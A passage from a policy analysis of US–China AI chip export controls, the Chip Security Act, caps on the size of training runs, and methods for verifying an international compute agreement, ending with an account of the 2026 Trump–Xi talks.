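The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. Commerce could choose checks that use signal delay to estimate a chip's location, or accept only periodic audits.

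That choice could greatly weaken the law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a company that knows when inspectors are coming could move chips back before they arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and random requests like those Avellar and Grunewald describe would largely address it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its announcement about neoclouds two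 weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

The negotiated defence bill includes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). If the bill becomes law in December and keeps the committee's deadline, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

China's internet regulator has cited American calls for tracking as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has argued that remote "kill switches" would give hackers a way to disable chips. A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch, because the chip only has to answer a challenge, not accept a command to shut down. But a Chinese customer can't easily confirm that Nvidia's software does nothing else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip would work out its own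 position and reveal only that it is in a permitted area. This would protect the owner's privacy, though the Chinese government would still have to trust the chip.

### Limits on large training runs

Governments can also use compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell the model. Ansari notes that European regulators rely on developers' own figures for training compute. The United States has no such threshold for domestic developers, and export law gives BIS no power to set one.

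Proposed international agreements would go further by banning training runs above a ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how many H200s would be needed to reach each ceiling in 30 days at 40 per cent of top speed, and which of four models from 2025 would have exceeded it.

| Ceiling in operations | H200s for a 30-day run | Models over the ceiling |
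|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 1,000 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Max, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁵ | about 10,000 | Qwen3-Max, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ | about 1 million | none |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes the lowest ceiling. That ceiling would stop most frontier development, but inspectors would have to find quite small clusters to enforce it. The highest ceiling is much easier to enforce but would have allowed every model in the table.

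Any fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ after three years to keep covering equally capable models. Developers can also improve a finished model with relatively little extra training, or train it on a stronger model's answers. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for training that builds on an existing model.

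### How could the United States and China check an agreement?

If both governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would list its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors from the other country or an international agency would check samples of the chips, and cameras would record anyone moving them. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than about 16 H100s.

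Each side would also want to know whether the other had hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. If a country actively hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

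Other evidence can narrow the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from companies that supply data-centre equipment, whistleblower reports, and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspecting only declared sites is not enough. International inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s partly because they concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared.

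The hardest task is to check what the declared chips compute without exposing company secrets. One method is to repeat some of the work. The operator saves the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used. An inspector picks an interval at random, runs the same calculation on another computer, and compares the results, which would differ if the record were false.

This works only if both governments trust the other computer and the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could check it later. The device is still a schematic design.

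Inspectors could also measure a chip's electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to an H200. Its recordings include a realistic form of cheating, in which training is hidden among ordinary user requests, but a treaty would have to cover many kinds of chip across thousands of servers.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections and serial-number checks | In use for export controls |
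| Satellite images | Reliable for large sites that nobody has tried to hide |
| Location checks by delay | Working prototype; Nvidia plans wider use |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Works with cooperative operators; unproven against cheating |
| Recording all of a cluster's traffic | Design only |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Existing counters aren't tamper-resistant; secure versions need years of research |

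*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors can stay in a data centre, they rely less on verification features built into the chips. The draft treaty would also have operators switch off any chips that inspectors can't check well enough. Both options are technically simple, but they would require Microsoft and Alibaba to accept foreign inspectors among their most valuable equipment.

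Limits on AI research would be even harder to verify. Many experiments need few chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on the work itself would give high confidence only if they covered nearly all relevant clusters.

### What if most of China's chips are Chinese?

If China declared its chips, American inspectors could compare the list with Nvidia's sales records. The records would provide a fairly good count of the Nvidia chips sold to China. They could also help count smuggled ones, because a buyer in Malaysia, for example, would have to explain where its chips went if it couldn't produce them. But the records wouldn't help inspectors count Huawei's chips.

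Nvidia's share of the AI chips shipped in China fell from about 55 per cent in 2025 to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. The table illustrates the effect on verification by showing how much compute China could leave out of its declaration without contradicting the evidence. It assumes that China has chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the same proportions, that the count based on Nvidia's records is accurate to within 5 per cent, and that foreign estimates of Chinese production are accurate to within 30 per cent. The last column shows how quickly the undeclared compute could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations if China could connect it all.

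| Nvidia's share | Possible gap in Nvidia chips | Possible gap in Chinese chips | Total | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55,000 | 270,000 | 325,000 | 90 days |
| 34% | 34,000 | 396,000 | 430,000 | 68 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 540,000 | 550,000 | 53 days |

The error may be more than 30 per cent, given how far Huawei's output in 2026 has exceeded SemiAnalysis's forecast. But satellite images would probably reveal a single site with hundreds of thousands of chips. To hide the chips, China would have to spread them over many smaller sites, which would make a large training run harder.

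As Nvidia's share falls, its sales records become useful mainly for catching violations that involve Nvidia chips. An agreement would then need inspectors at Chinese factories. They would have to count finished chips, not just silicon wafers, because if SMIC secretly raised its yield from 45 to 60 per cent, the same wafers would produce a third more chips.

Nvidia's records wouldn't be enough to check the United States either. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and designs most of its own chips. TSMC's production records would cover both companies, so China would probably ask for those.

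### Does denying chips help or hurt an agreement?

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that a lead in compute gives American developers time for safety work. The best Chinese models of 2026 were only about four to eight months behind on most measures, so if American developers all stopped training stronger models for six months, their Chinese rivals could nearly catch up. A longer lead would allow a longer pause, if companies chose to take one.

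A stronger argument is that Washington can offer to relax its controls, which Beijing clearly wants. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in November that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so permission to buy more is a weak offer. Beijing would probably value access to Blackwell chips, foreign data centres or chipmaking equipment more.

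Critics reply that denying China chips makes an agreement harder to reach and to verify. It gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which foreigners can't count from sales records, and the offer of American chips loses its value as Chinese chips improve. It also makes openness riskier for Beijing, because a full inventory of SMIC's factories would help inspectors verify a treaty but would also show Washington which machines and suppliers to target next.

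Supporters of export controls are right that Beijing was funding domestic chips long before 2022 and still limits imports when Washington allows sales, so selling China more Nvidia chips wouldn't ensure that outsiders could count its compute. They can add that verification is most useful between governments that don't trust each other, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear weapons while they were still rivals. But each side has to let the other's inspectors in, and Beijing has little reason to do that if it expects Washington to use what they find to tighten the controls.

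Both arguments suggest that Washington's leverage will shrink, especially if Chinese memory production stops limiting Huawei's output around 2028. The defence bill would bar Blackwell sales for 18 months. That would make the threat to withhold chips more credible, but it would also stop the president from offering them in a deal until about mid-2028 unless Congress changed the law.

Avellar and Grunewald see a practical benefit in starting with export controls, because governments could test inspections and location checks before they need them for a treaty. The tests would show whether the technology works, but not whether China would accept it, since export controls apply to one side and a treaty would have to apply to both.

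### Have the two governments discussed chips?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and talked about AI safety, but they did not reach a deal on chips. Their May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The US and Chinese governments made more progress at the White House on 24 September, when they announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communication about AI incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls a safety channel. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The channel could help the governments avoid a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it doesn't require either of them to count chips or limit training.

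The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls with the remote-access rule. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details of them. The talks also covered about $60 billion of tariff cuts and larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods, and both sides agreed to continue their trade truce.

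The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a concession on chips in return for tariffs, farm purchases or AI guardrails, and they don't make clear how much the leaders discussed chips in person.

Lutnick set a precedent for such a trade in July 2025, when he linked the return of H20 sales to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. China could apply similar pressure in November 2026, when its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Its Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule. Garcia Herrero thought Chinese officials needed to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team before the G20 summit in Miami in December.
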